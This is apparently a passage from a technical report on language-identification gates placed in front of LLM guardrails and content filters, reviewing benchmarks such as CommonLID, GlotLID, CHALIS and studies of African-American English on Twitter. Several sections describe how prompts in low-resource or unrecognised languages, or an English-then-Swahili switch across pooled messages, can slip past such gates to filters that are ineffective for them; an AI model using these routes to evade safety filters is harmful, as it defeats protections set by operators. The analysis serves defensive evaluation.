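The supported languages depend on the tier and the type of check. The Classic tier's content filters cover only English, French and Spanish. Word filters cover only those three languages, even when a customer's other filters cover far more. In the Standard tier, the check for topics that the customer has banned covers Hausa and Zulu, but the filters for harmful content don't. The banned-topics check also covers Hindi in Latin letters, while the harmful-content filters list Hindi but not that variant. A single list of allowed languages would therefore overstate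 the protection for some users, unless it included only languages that every check supports.

AWS warns about unsupported languages but doesn't describe a rule that blocks them, so an operator who wants to accept only supported languages needs a separate gate in front of the guardrails. If that gate were LLM Guard's scanner, a Hausa prompt that the scanner couldn't identify would pass through and reach content filters that AWS calls ineffective for Hausa.

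## Low-resource languages: the CommonLID and GlotLID tests

LLM Guard's classifier has no label for Hausa, but several identifiers with longer label sets have one. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released CommonLID in January 2026 to test such identifiers on ordinary web text. It contains 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties, including 16,455 lines of Hausa. More than eighty volunteers labeled lines in languages they know, and the researchers then ran eight identifiers on the dataset.

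### How the volunteers labeled the lines

The text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each volunteer chose a language, saw documents that an existing identifier had labeled as that language, and highlighted the lines that were actually in it. The researchers removed lines under 10 characters and most of the stray English. The remaining lines average 216 characters, which is longer than many messages to a chatbot.

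Only 13 percent of the lines had more than one annotator. On those lines, annotators disagreed 3.2 percent of the time, most often about the kind of Arabic. Some labels are probably wrong. For example, one line labeled Uzbek appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters, but the researchers list GlotLID's answer of Uyghur as an error.

Uzbek has 43,189 lines of text, Polish has one, and about 30 of the 109 languages have fewer than 100. The average score weights every language equally, so mislabeling the one Polish line can lower it as much as mislabeling all the Uzbek lines.

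### Scores on clean text and web text

The researchers also ran the programs on FLORES+, a standard set of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia articles. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for five of the eight programs. The number in parentheses is how many languages the program covers, meaning how many it has a label for.

| Identifier | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all 109 languages |
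|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| CLD2 (158-language version) | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| fastText (Meta's model for about 200 languages) | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) | 34.3 |

Each score in the first two columns is an average over a different set of languages, so the table doesn't show which program is best. CLD2 has the highest covered score on CommonLID, but it covers 28 fewer languages than GlotLID. When the researchers combined CommonLID with five other test sets and kept only 76 languages that both programs cover, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7. The drop from FLORES+ to CommonLID reflects a change in languages as well as the move from clean text to web text.

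In the last column, a program scores zero for every language it has no label for. GlotLID covers 96 of the 109 languages, so its score falls to 68.6 × 96/109, or 60.4. CLD2 covers only 68 languages, so its score falls much further.

Neither kind of average is enough to predict a gate's errors. A program with no label for Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, scores zero for it whether it labels the text Swahili or English. But an English-only gate would reject the text if it were labeled Swahili and admit it if it were labeled English.

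Some of the errors behind the low scores also wouldn't affect a gate. CommonLID has separate labels for Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, and the researchers didn't merge them. If a program identifies a line labeled "Arabic" as "Modern Standard Arabic", the result counts as wrong, but an English-only gate would correctly reject the line under either label.

Scores also depend heavily on the setup. In *AfroScope*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) tested identifiers on 10,696 CommonLID lines in 25 African languages. GlotLID scored 94.3, and AfroLID, which was built for African languages, scored 90.5. In the test by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, AfroLID scored 43.5 on the 23 languages it covers, possibly because the full dataset contains a lot of English, Vietnamese and Uzbek, which a program for African languages labels as African. If so, the lower score is more relevant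 to a gate, which has to handle text in any language.

### Trained on the Bible

For many low-resource languages, the only text researchers can easily collect is a Bible translation. Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) found in *ConLID* that 1,254 of the 2,099 languages in GlotLID's training collection had no other text.

An identifier trained on Bible text alone scored 99.6 on unseen Bible passages, for languages with at least 10,000 training sentences. On a mixture of chat logs, scraped web pages and machine translation data, it scored 59.3. The second figure covers 202 languages instead of 1,400, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of languages alone can't easily explain a 40-point gap. People rarely write to chatbots in the style of the Bible, so an identifier's published score for a low-resource language may greatly overstate how well it would work as a safety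 gate.

Language identification can fail even for a language with many speakers. Somali has about 25 million, and fastText's 176-language model has a label for it. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) tested that model on 40 Somali texts mixed with 160 in English, Arabic, French and Swahili. The model recognized three of the 40 Somali texts, while GlotLID recognized 29. An older program called langdetect had the highest F1 score for Somali, 88.4 against GlotLID's 82.9. With so few texts, that difference could be chance, and Dahir was the only annotator.

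If Somali were in the declared scope, a gate using the fastText model could wrongly reject 37 of the 40 texts. If Somali were outside it, the outcome would depend on which labels those 37 texts received. GlotLID mislabeled 11 texts as other African languages, such as Oromo, Wolof and Kinyarwanda. A gate that accepts only English, French and Arabic would therefore have correctly rejected all 11, despite the wrong labels.

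### Texts the identifiers never found

CommonLID probably makes identifiers look better than they are, because the researchers used identifiers to find the text. They had little choice, since a volunteer looking for Kikuyu in a random sample of web pages might never find any.

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in some language, and the identifiers assign 700 of them to it and label the other 300 English. Volunteers for that language see only the 700, so a program that finds those same pages has a recall of 100 percent in the test but 70 percent on the full crawl. An English-only gate would wrongly admit the 300 missing pages.

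The bias is smaller than this example implies, because the researchers combined the results of several identifiers and the volunteers labeled individual lines, some of which can be hard to identify even when the page as a whole is easy. But the researchers used GlotLID and OpenLID to help select the text and then tested both on it.

The cleaning step may have removed more hard cases. To remove stray English, the researchers ran an older identifier, langid.py, on the lines that volunteers had labeled as other languages. They deleted short lines that it labeled English and longer lines that it scored above 0.7 for English. They exempted Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and Southern Sotho because langid.py mistook too much genuine text in those languages for English.

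This is direct evidence of the error that matters most to an English-only gate, which is mistaking another language for English. Nigerian Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, so confusing the two is understandable, but Shona and Southern Sotho are Bantu languages and aren't related to English. In the languages that weren't exempt, the dataset no longer contains any genuine lines that langid.py mistook for English.

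### Large language models as identifiers

In the comparison by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on widely supported languages but fell far behind on African ones, where it scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. GPT-5's average false positive rate on these languages was 0.29 percent, about six times GlotLID's.

The test probably favored GlotLID because, for many low-resource languages, the test text came from the Bible, which is also most of what GlotLID trained on. To limit the cost, the researchers used only about 15,000 texts, or roughly 11 for each of the 1,351 languages in the largest comparison.

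Kwon and colleagues tested newer models on 640 African languages, with 100 texts per language:

| Identifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4 |
| GlotLID | 69.1 |
| Kwon and colleagues' own identifier | 97.7 |

GlotLID scored higher than the language models even though its training data lacks more than 100 of the 640 languages. If it scored zero on those, its average on the rest was about 85. The identifier that scored 97.7 had an advantage because it was trained on text from the same sources as the test. Developers have since released stronger language models, which may do better.

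These scores don't show how often the models label text in African languages as English, so they don't rule out using a large language model as an English-only gate.

### Text in a language the program doesn't know

In 2023, Kargaran and colleagues measured how much harder language identification becomes when a text could be in any language. They compared programs in pairs on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the easy test, they kept only the languages that both programs covered and told the programs which languages those were. In the realistic test, they included all the translations, in more than 370 languages, and let each program use its full label set. In both tests, they averaged the scores over the shared languages.

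CLD3's score on 100 languages fell from 92.2 in the easy version to 54.4 in the realistic one. The texts in those languages were the same in both versions, and CLD3 had only three more labels to choose from in the realistic one, so nearly all of the drop must have come from text in other languages that received one of CLD3's labels. GlotLID's score on the same languages fell only from 95.2 to 86.8. It had 1,832 labels, so it had a correct label for most of the added text.

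Of the published tests, this one is closest to how a gate is used, because a gate also receives text in languages its identifier doesn't cover.

A confidence threshold helped a little. A threshold of 0.7 raised CLD3's score in the realistic version from 54.4 to 61.8, recovering about a fifth of the loss, and a threshold of 0.5 raised GlotLID's from 86.8 to 90.3. But thresholds also discard correct labels. Over all 374 languages GlotLID shared with the test, the 0.5 threshold lowered its score from 75.0 to 73.4.

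One reason for such losses is that related languages split the score between them. Kargaran and colleagues suggest adding the scores of a language's varieties to that of the broader language, for example adding Twi to Akan in Ghana. A gate could apply the same idea to its whole declared scope V, and admit a text if

Σ p(ℓ) > t, with the sum running over the languages ℓ in V

Suppose a text scores 0.45 for Akan and 0.40 for Twi, both languages are in scope, and the threshold t is 0.7. Neither score is high enough alone, but their sum of 0.85 is. Summing in-scope scores reduces false rejections, but it doesn't stop a text in an unlisted language from being accepted if it scores highly for an in-scope one.

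A model can also fail to recognize a language that is on its label list. The 2023 version of GlotLID had labels for Abkhazian, Veps and Gilyak, but it had trained on fewer than 30 sentences in each and never used these labels when tested on the Declaration. It labeled 44 sentences of Gilyak, a language of Russia's Far East, as Russian, so a gate with Russian in its declared scope would have admitted them.

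GlotLID had enough training text for Tetum, a language spoken in East Timor, and identified it well in its own test set. But it didn't label any sentence in the Tetum version of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as Tetum. The researchers suspect that the style of the text was too different from the training data. An operator therefore can't tell from a program's list of labels alone which languages it will recognize.

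In some countries, the gaps include many of the languages people speak. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reviews recent identifiers, including GlotLID and the African-language identifiers above, and concludes that none is reliable for Senegal's national languages other than Wolof.

Longer label sets help. On two broad test sets, one of human rights texts and one of stories, identifiers trained on Kwon and colleagues' data averaged 75.3, compared with 67.3 for those trained on other data. Their collection covers more of the languages in these tests, but it also contains a wider range of text, so the extra labels may not account for the whole difference.

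### Which languages get mistaken for which

Foroutan and colleagues trained their own identifier, also called ConLID, on GlotLID's data. They trained it both to predict the correct label and to represent texts in the same language by similar vectors and texts in different languages by dissimilar ones, so that it would rely less on a text's subject and style. ConLID raised the F1 score on the Declaration from 73.8 to 77.0 for low-resource languages, and by less than a point for the others.

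The model made 3,448 errors on the Declaration, and 99.6 percent of them were between languages that share a script. For most of the languages it handled badly, it chose fewer than 10 different wrong labels out of 2,099, usually those of closely related languages. A gate for Greek or Thai is therefore fairly safe from this kind of error. A gate for English is much more exposed, because about 1,700 of the languages in the training collection use Latin letters.

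The researchers also counted errors by the amount of training data. They call a language high-resource if it has at least 10,000 training sentences.

| Language of the text | Labeled as another high-resource language | Labeled as another low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| **High-resource** | 2,182 | 440 |
| **Low-resource** | 528 | 281 |

The test had 330 high-resource languages, which averaged about eight errors each, and 30 low-resource ones, which averaged about 27. Roughly two thirds of the errors on low-resource text gave it a high-resource label, but this is weak evidence of a bias toward major languages because about four fifths of the labels were high-resource. This definition of high-resource includes even Aguaruna, a language of the Peruvian Amazon, so the table gives little idea of how often low-resource text is labeled English or Spanish.

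Identifiers also disagree more often on rarer languages. The researchers ran ConLID on web pages that GlotLID had already labeled. The two programs agreed on 90.6 percent of the pages with high-resource labels and 58.6 percent of those with low-resource labels. Since at least one program is wrong whenever they disagree, their error rates on the low-resource pages add up to at least 41.4 percent, so one of them mislabeled at least 20.7 percent of those pages. The researchers believe GlotLID was usually at fault, but they had no human labels to check this.

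Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list ten lines from CommonLID that GlotLID mislabeled. Eight are in English, French, Spanish or Chinese, and most consist largely of names, tags or references. GlotLID labeled a list of English tags for football clubs as Banjar (a language of Borneo), the title of a piano quartet by Fauré as Afrikaans, and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho. A gate with English and French in its declared scope would have falsely rejected all three.

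None of the ten is a low-resource text labeled as a major language. The best evidence on such cases is GlotLID's own test set, which has up to 1,000 sentences in each language. According to Kargaran and colleagues, GlotLID gave the label Spanish to 1,952 sentences filed under other languages, so only 34 percent of the sentences it labeled Spanish were filed under Spanish. The largest group, 156 sentences, was filed under Piaroa, which is spoken where Spanish is the dominant official language. The rest were filed under at least a dozen other languages.

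Some of these labels were probably correct. The researchers suspect that the texts collected as Piaroa include Spanish sentences. When they read the test sentences for Dinka, a language of South Sudan, they found 377 clearly in English. The true number of errors is therefore lower than 1,952, but nobody can say by how much without checking the sentences.

The researchers then repeated the Spanish text 100 times, since Spanish is far more common on the web than Piaroa. The share of Spanish labels that were correct rose from 34 to 99 percent. This solves the problem for someone collecting Spanish text, but a gate with Spanish in its declared scope still lets in the same 1,952 sentences.

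### Why a high score can be wrong

Wrong labels sometimes come with low scores, so a threshold can catch them. GlotLID's training data contained no text in the Cherokee syllabary. Given Cherokee sentences in this script, the program spread its score almost evenly over languages in several other scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Without a threshold, it labeled 81 of the sentences Mandarin. Even a low threshold should have stopped most of them.

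But a text can also be in an unlisted language and get a very high score. The reason lies in how the program turns raw scores into final ones. If English and French are the only serious candidates, softmax gives English a final score of

p(English) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is English's raw score minus French's. Only the difference counts. Suppose an ordinary English sentence has raw scores of 12 for English and 7 for French. A sentence in an unlisted creole fits both languages badly, with raw scores of 3 and −2. The difference is 5 both times, so both sentences get a final score of 99.3 percent for English. The raw scores suggested that the creole wasn't really English, but the final score no longer contains that information.

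Longer texts can make this worse in a generative identifier such as CLD2, which multiplies the evidence from each piece of text as if the pieces were independent. Suppose each piece of a text in an unlisted language is 1.2 times as probable under the English model as under any other. After 50 pieces, English is ahead by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000. The program then assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong language, although each piece favored English only slightly.

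A program's scores are well calibrated if, for example, 95 percent of the labels it gives with a score of 0.95 are correct. Kargaran and colleagues found that GlotLID's scores were well calibrated except at some low scores. But they used GlotLID's own test set, in which every text is in a language the program has a label for, so the result doesn't show whether the scores are reliable for text in other languages.

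For a text in an unlisted language, every label is wrong, whatever its score. If a share u of the messages with score s are in unlisted languages, and the program is calibrated on the rest, the share of correct labels is

s × (1 − u)

Suppose 1,000 messages get the label English with a score of 0.95. If all of them are in listed languages, about 950 should be in English. If 200 are in unlisted languages, only about 760 should be, and the gate wrongly admits about 240 messages instead of about 50. An operator can't tell the two cases apart from the scores, because every score is 0.95 in both.

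Calibration can also get worse as accuracy improves. Kwon and colleagues found that training on mutually intelligible varieties together, such as Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic, raised F1 scores but made the probabilities less reliable. A gate that uses a probability threshold could therefore perform worse after an upgrade to a more accurate identifier, unless the operator resets the threshold.

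Identifiers built on fastText also have no built-in way to detect unfamiliar text. To save memory, GlotLID assigns all character sequences to a fixed set of a million slots. A sequence that never appeared in the training data still gets a slot, and the program uses the values it learned for that slot from other sequences. As Foroutan and colleagues point out, GlotLID therefore returns a label even for text made up of sequences that weren't in its training data.

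ConLID stores the runs themselves, so it can count how many in a text are new. The researchers used this count to look for usable text among web pages that GlotLID had labeled "undetermined". They accepted a page only if fewer than 5 percent of its runs were new, ConLID's score was above 0.95, and it passed three simpler checks. In Bengali script, about 3 percent of the pages passed, and the researchers attributed most of the failures to noise.

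A gate could use the same count to reject unfamiliar text even when the score is high. This should work well for text like the Cherokee sentences, but probably less well for a creole based on French or English, because most of the creole's runs of two to five letters also occur in languages on the list.

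## Short and informal messages: English on Twitter

Identifiers do badly on low-resource languages partly because they have little text to learn from. They have plenty of English text, but still mislabel a good deal of English in short, informal messages. For a gate whose declared scope includes English, these errors cause false rejections, and they affect some English speakers more than others.

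### Starting odds

Suppose an identifier treats a common language as 100 times as likely as a rare one before it reads anything. It then reads a message in the rare language, in which each character sequence is 1.5 times as probable under the rare language's model as under the common one's. If the program treats the sequences as independent, the odds in favor of the rare language after n sequences are

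1.5ⁿ / 100

Eleven sequences give 1.5¹¹, or about 86, so the program still chooses the common language. Twelve give about 130, and the program switches to the rare one. Twelve overlapping four-character sequences span 15 characters, so the program would mislabel any shorter text in the rare language.

A confidence threshold catches only some of these errors. A score of 0.9 requires odds of 9 to 1, which the rare language reaches after 17 sequences. Between 6 and 16 sequences, neither language reaches 0.9 and the program abstains. With five or fewer, the starting odds still favor the common language so strongly that the program returns it with a score above 0.9. If that language is English, an English-only gate admits the message.

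Classifiers such as fastText have no separate term for the prior probability of each language, but they learn it implicitly from their training data. A classifier trained on 100 English texts for every Swahili one will tend to label a message as English when the message contains few clues to its language.

Training on equal amounts of each language reduces this bias, but short text remains hard to identify. Meister and colleagues trained fastText and their own subword method on 500 texts in each of 235 languages. On the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, fastText had an F1 score of 84.9 and the new method 86.6. On Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences from volunteers, fastText scored 16.0 and the new method 42.0. The two tests cover different languages in different proportions, so length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

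### Accuracy by length

Phones often have to identify a language from very little text, for example to choose an autocorrect dictionary. Apple's *Language Identification from Very Short Strings* describes a small neural network that reads text character by character in both directions. Apple tested it on strings of 10 characters, or one to two words, but published only charts of which languages it confused. Toftrup, Sørensen and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the network in *A reproduction of Apple's bi-directional LSTM models for language identification* and compared it with other programs on 10-character strings in 20 languages that use Latin letters. The table gives the percentage of strings each program labeled correctly.

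| Identifier | Prose | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's design, rebuilt | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| fastText, retrained on the same data | 77.9 | 84.1 |
| fastText, ready-made model | 70.5 | 67.7 |
| langid.py | 61.7 | 53.5 |

A gate would probably do worse, because the researchers limited every program to the 20 languages in the test. Even with that limit, the rebuilt network mislabeled about 15 percent of the English prose strings, which an English-only gate would falsely reject. The retrained fastText model was also biased toward English, French and Dutch whatever the text's language, which could cause false admissions.

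On prose, the network's top three choices included the correct language 96 percent of the time. That might be good enough for a phone that can load three dictionaries, but a gate must either admit or reject the message.

Accuracy improves quickly with text length. Van der Goot (2025), in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, trained five types of identifier on texts cut to 10, 100 or 1,000 characters. In most setups, accuracy was about the same at 100 characters as at 1,000, but much lower at 10. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) tested a simple classifier on six languages. The classifier correctly labeled 84.0 percent of texts under 50 characters, 95.6 percent of those between 50 and 150, and all the longer ones.

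Larger models can do well on short text if it is clean. The 2026 transformer classifier *lid-neural-25.2*, from olaverse, covers 25 languages and builds on XLM-RoBERTa, as LLM Guard's classifier does. It correctly labeled 98.2 percent of single questions, and a companion model for longer text correctly labeled 99.9 percent of passages. But the text was machine-generated, with questions such as "What causes ocean tides?", and olaverse hasn't tested the model on social media.

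Very short messages may have no single correct language, which is why Ortiz Suarez and colleagues left lines under 10 characters out of CommonLID. A gate still has to admit or reject messages such as "ok" and "no", which people write in many languages.

Informal writing causes errors beyond those caused by short length. When van der Goot trained fastText on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and religious text, it correctly labeled 96 to 98 percent of new texts from those sources but only 72.4 percent of social media posts, most of them tweets. The best of the five identifiers on these posts, a simple generative model, scored 85.7 percent, while a far larger pretrained transformer scored 69.9 percent. Since van der Goot generally used at most the first 100 characters of each text, length is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

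Van der Goot also trained a model on 2,034 languages and tested it on 1,000 texts in each. Its average accuracy was 94.4 percent, but it recognized only 87.8 percent of the English texts. Its precision for English was 82.75 percent, so it labeled about 180 of the two million texts in other languages as English. An English-only gate using this model would have rejected 12 percent of the English texts and admitted about 0.01 percent of the others. Some of the apparent errors come from wrong labels in the data. The false admission rate would be higher if many users wrote in the languages that the model confuses with English.

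### African-American English

African-American English is a dialect of American English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Millions of people speak it, including some who aren't African American, though not all African Americans do. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) tested how well language identifiers recognize the dialect as English.

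The researchers started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users had sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial makeup of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged the figures for each user. A statistical model learned which words were associated with which populations. They selected users whose language the model associated at least 80 percent with African-American areas, and did the same for white areas. This gave them 830,000 tweets in the first group and 7.3 million in the second.

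The method seems to have found African-American English. Three constructions typical of the dialect, including the "be" in "I be tripping", were 9 to 14 times as common in the first group as in the second. The method doesn't establish any individual's race or dialect.

langid.py labeled 13.2 percent of the tweets in the first group as non-English, compared with 7.6 percent in the second. Almost all of these labels were wrong. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had failed to label as English, and only three were clearly in another language.

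Twitter's identifier sometimes returned no label. An English-only gate that accepted unlabeled tweets (failing open) would have falsely rejected about 8.4 percent of the first group and 5.9 percent of the second. Rejecting unlabeled tweets (failing closed) would have raised those rates to about 24.4 and 17.6 percent, roughly tripling the false rejections in both groups and widening the gap between them from 2.5 to 6.8 percentage points.

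The first group's tweets might have been harder to identify only because they were shorter. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) checked this in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* by comparing tweets of similar length. They ran four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half from each group. This time they selected individual tweets by their language instead of selecting users. The table shows the percentage of the shortest and longest tweets that each identifier labeled as English.

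| Identifier | Up to 5 words, African-American group | Up to 5 words, white group | Over 15 words, African-American group | Over 15 words, white group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

For three of the four programs, the gap between the two groups was widest for the shortest tweets. With Twitter's identifier, the gap on these tweets was almost 20 points, though it reversed for the longest tweets. The fourth program, langid.py, did badly on very short tweets from both groups, and its gap was widest, at 7 points, for tweets of 6 to 10 words. Short tweets also matter more for the first group, because about 42 percent of its tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer.

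A confidence threshold wouldn't catch all of these errors. langid.py labeled the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with a confidence above 99.9 percent. Here "den" means "then" and "finna" means "is about to". The label is probably due to "af" and "den", which are also common Danish words. An English-only gate would reject this tweet at any ordinary threshold. LLM Guard's more permissive rule would also reject it if its classifier made the same mistake with a label on its list.

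The tweets date from 2013 and the researchers queried the commercial services in 2017, so the results don't describe current products. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current identifiers, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues still cited this line of research in 2026 as evidence that identifiers do worse on social media and nonstandard English.

A system may still handle a message unsafely after the gate correctly admits it as English. The researchers counted African-American English as English, which is reasonable for a language label. But if a developer tested a system only with prompts in standard English, the results may not fully apply to users who write in the dialect. Content filters can also treat the dialect differently. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely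 to label tweets in African-American English as offensive.

### Correcting the identifier

In their 2016 paper, Blodgett and colleagues also tried to correct langid.py with the statistical model they had used to select the tweets. The model had four categories of language, for African-American, Hispanic, Asian and white populations. Most non-English words had ended up in the Asian category, so text that fitted the other three was nearly always English. The corrected program kept langid.py's answer if it was English. It changed any other answer to English if the model gave the African-American, Hispanic and white categories a combined probability of at least 90 percent.

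On tweets from 2014, the correction raised recall from 80.1 to 99.5 percent for the African-American group and from 96.8 to 99.9 percent for the white group. The gap almost disappeared, but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had used the same model to choose the test tweets, keeping those that it associated more than 80 percent with one of the two groups. Most of these tweets would have met the condition for changing the label to English.

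A year later, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017) created a fairer test in *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*. They drew 10,502 tweets at random from around the world and labeled them by hand. They excluded automatically generated tweets and 770 whose language was ambiguous, such as "Vegas!", which left 8,366 tweets, 3,758 in English and 4,608 in other languages.

The correction raised langid.py's recall for English from 88.6 to 93.0 percent, while precision stayed at 92.3 percent. For an English-only gate, false rejections fell from about 430 to 260, and false admissions rose from about 280 to 290. Most of the benefit came from short tweets. Recall rose from 80.7 to 91.9 percent for tweets of up to five words, but only from 97.2 to 97.5 percent for the longest ones.

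The correction was less clearly worthwhile for Twitter's identifier, where it prevented about 220 false rejections but raised false admissions from about 70 to 90. An operator who cares mainly about keeping untested languages out might decline it, even though it makes the identifier more accurate overall.

Retraining langid.py on about 74,000 labeled tweets worked better than adding the correction. Recall rose to 94.0 percent, with about as many false admissions as before. Training it on tweets it had labeled itself with at least 98 percent confidence barely helped, because many of those labels were wrong, and the tweets it confidently labeled non-English were generally English.

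Even the retrained program did worse on English from some countries. It recognized 97 percent of English tweets from the United States but only 76 percent of the 161 from Indonesia, and the correction made almost no difference for the Indonesian tweets. A developer who tests a gate only on American English could underestimate false rejections of English from other countries.

### Pooling several messages

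A gate in a chat system can also get more text by pooling a user's messages, since several short messages that are ambiguous on their own may be easy to identify together. Van der Goot describes a dataset that Lui and Baldwin built this way. They identified the language of each user's tweets as a set and sampled from users who wrote mainly in one language.

Pooling a writer's messages should help speakers of African-American English too, since all four identifiers did much better on longer tweets from this group. But it wouldn't necessarily remove the disparity. If an identifier mistakes a writer's usual spellings for Danish, adding more messages can reinforce the mistake. Even on tweets of more than 15 words, langid.py failed to recognize 3.8 percent of the African-American group's tweets as English, compared with 0.2 percent of the white group's.

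A user's first message has no earlier messages to pool with. If someone writes in the rare language from the first example, and each message contains four character sequences, the pooled odds favor that language only after the third message. If the common language is in scope and the gate uses no threshold, it has already admitted the first two messages, and the model has answered them. To avoid this, the application could answer a short first message such as "hi" with a fixed greeting, without calling the model, and wait for more text. It could also ask the user to choose a language, though people can choose one and write in another.

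Pooling also fails when a user changes language. Suppose the earlier messages contain 20 character sequences that each favor English over Swahili by a factor of 1.5. The user then writes a Swahili message with 12 sequences, each favoring Swahili by the same factor. With equal starting odds, the new message alone would favor Swahili by 130 to 1. Pooling it with the earlier messages instead favors English by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, so English gets a score of 0.96 and the gate admits the Swahili message. An attacker could exploit this by chatting in English before switching to an untested language.

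Pooling only the last few messages lets the gate detect a switch sooner but gives it less text to classify. A better rule is to judge each message alone when it is long enough and use the earlier ones only when it is not. This would catch the Swahili message in the example, while an "ok" in the middle of an English conversation would still count as English. A very short Swahili message would also count as English, so a user could switch to Swahili undetected by keeping every message short. To catch that, the gate would also have to pool the recent short messages separately from the older English ones.

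## Closely related languages: the CHALIS and OpenLID-v3 tests

"Je to obrovský problém" is a correct sentence in both Czech and Slovak, and means "It is a huge problem" in both. No single label is right for it, and more training data wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which language the writer intended. Only evidence from outside the sentence, such as the user's earlier messages, could settle that.

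Suppose Czech and Slovak users write the same sentences, all valid in both languages, and an identifier labels a fraction *a* of them Czech. A gate that accepts only Czech then wrongly admits *a* of the Slovak users' sentences and wrongly rejects 1 − *a* of the Czech users' sentences. These error rates add up to one, so a program that reads only the text can lower one only by raising the other.

Admitting the sentence from a Slovak user is arguably not an error, since a Czech tester might have typed exactly the same thing. The risk comes later, if the conversation continues in sentences that are only Slovak. Rejecting the sentence is harder to justify, because a gate with only Slovak in scope that labels it Czech rejects correct Slovak.

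### How identifiers label shared sentences

Tichý and Libovický collected sentences like this for CHALIS, a test set released in June 2026 that also covers transliterated and otherwise altered text. They chose four pairs of related languages: Czech and Slovak, Spanish and Catalan, Portuguese and Galician, and Danish and Norwegian. In two of the pairs, one language has far more speakers than the other. Spanish has about 500 million and Catalan 10 million, while Portuguese has 250 million and Galician 3 million.

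For each pair, the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words in each language and kept those on both lists. This left between 1,623 words (Spanish and Catalan) and 4,266 (Danish and Norwegian). They then searched news and Wikipedia text for sentences containing only shared words, scored each sentence with statistical models of the two languages, and ranked highest those that were probable in both. After removing near-duplicates and sentences made up mostly of names, they gave the top 1,200 for each pair to native speakers or advanced students, who marked whether each sentence was valid in their language. Czech, Slovak and Danish each had two annotators, who had to agree.

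This left 655 sentences valid in both Czech and Slovak, 642 in Spanish and Catalan, 1,143 in Portuguese and Galician, and 459 in Danish and Norwegian. The sentences average six to eight words. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each identifier assigned to the first language of the pair, to the second, and to any other language.

| Identifier | Czech / Slovak / other | Spanish / Catalan / other | Portuguese / Galician / other | Norwegian / Danish / other |
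|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (Meta's model for about 200 languages) | 38 / 62 / 0 | 76 / 15 / 9 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 56 / 43 / 1 |
| OpenLID | 91 / 9 / 0 | 72 / 1 / 27 | 68 / 31 / 1 | 67 / 29 / 4 |
| GlotLID | 83 / 17 / 0 | 81 / 12 / 7 | 97 / 2 / 1 | 57 / 43 / 0 |
| CLD3 | 71 / 21 / 8 | 55 / 34 / 11 | 50 / 47 / 3 | 44 / 50 / 6 |

The identifiers usually assign most of the sentences to the larger language. If a regional government in Spain ran a chatbot with only Galician in its declared scope, a gate using GlotLID would reject 98 percent of these sentences and one using OpenLID would reject 69 percent, although all of them are correct Galician.

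But the bias doesn't always favor the larger language. fastText labeled 62 percent of the Czech and Slovak sentences Slovak, although Slovak has half as many speakers. An operator therefore has to measure the bias for each program and each language pair. CLD3 split the sentences more evenly, but it was less accurate on CHALIS sentences that are made of shared words but valid in only one of the two languages. Its F1 scores on these ranged from 71 to 84, compared with 88 to 95 for GlotLID.

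Declaring both languages of a pair removes most of these errors. But OpenLID labeled 27 percent of the Spanish and Catalan sentences as some other language, so a gate that accepts both could still reject about 170 of the 642.

### Returning more than one label

CHALIS can't show how common such sentences are, because the researchers searched for them specifically. Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025) give a better idea in *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)*. They labeled ordinary sentences with every language each was valid in, choosing among Danish, Swedish and the two written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. About 5 percent of the 6,950 test sentences were valid in more than one of these. The share rose to 16 percent among sentences of fewer than six words, which matters for a chatbot because many messages are that short. Some Danish and Bokmål sentences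 differed only in a comma, and the researchers counted these as valid in both.

Identifiers were scored in two ways. Loose accuracy counts a label as correct if it is any one of the valid languages. Exact-match accuracy requires the full set of valid languages, so a program that returns a single label can't score above about 95 percent. GlotLID reached 97.2 percent on the loose measure and 93.4 percent on the exact one, close to that limit. OpenLID's exact-match accuracy was 90.2 percent.

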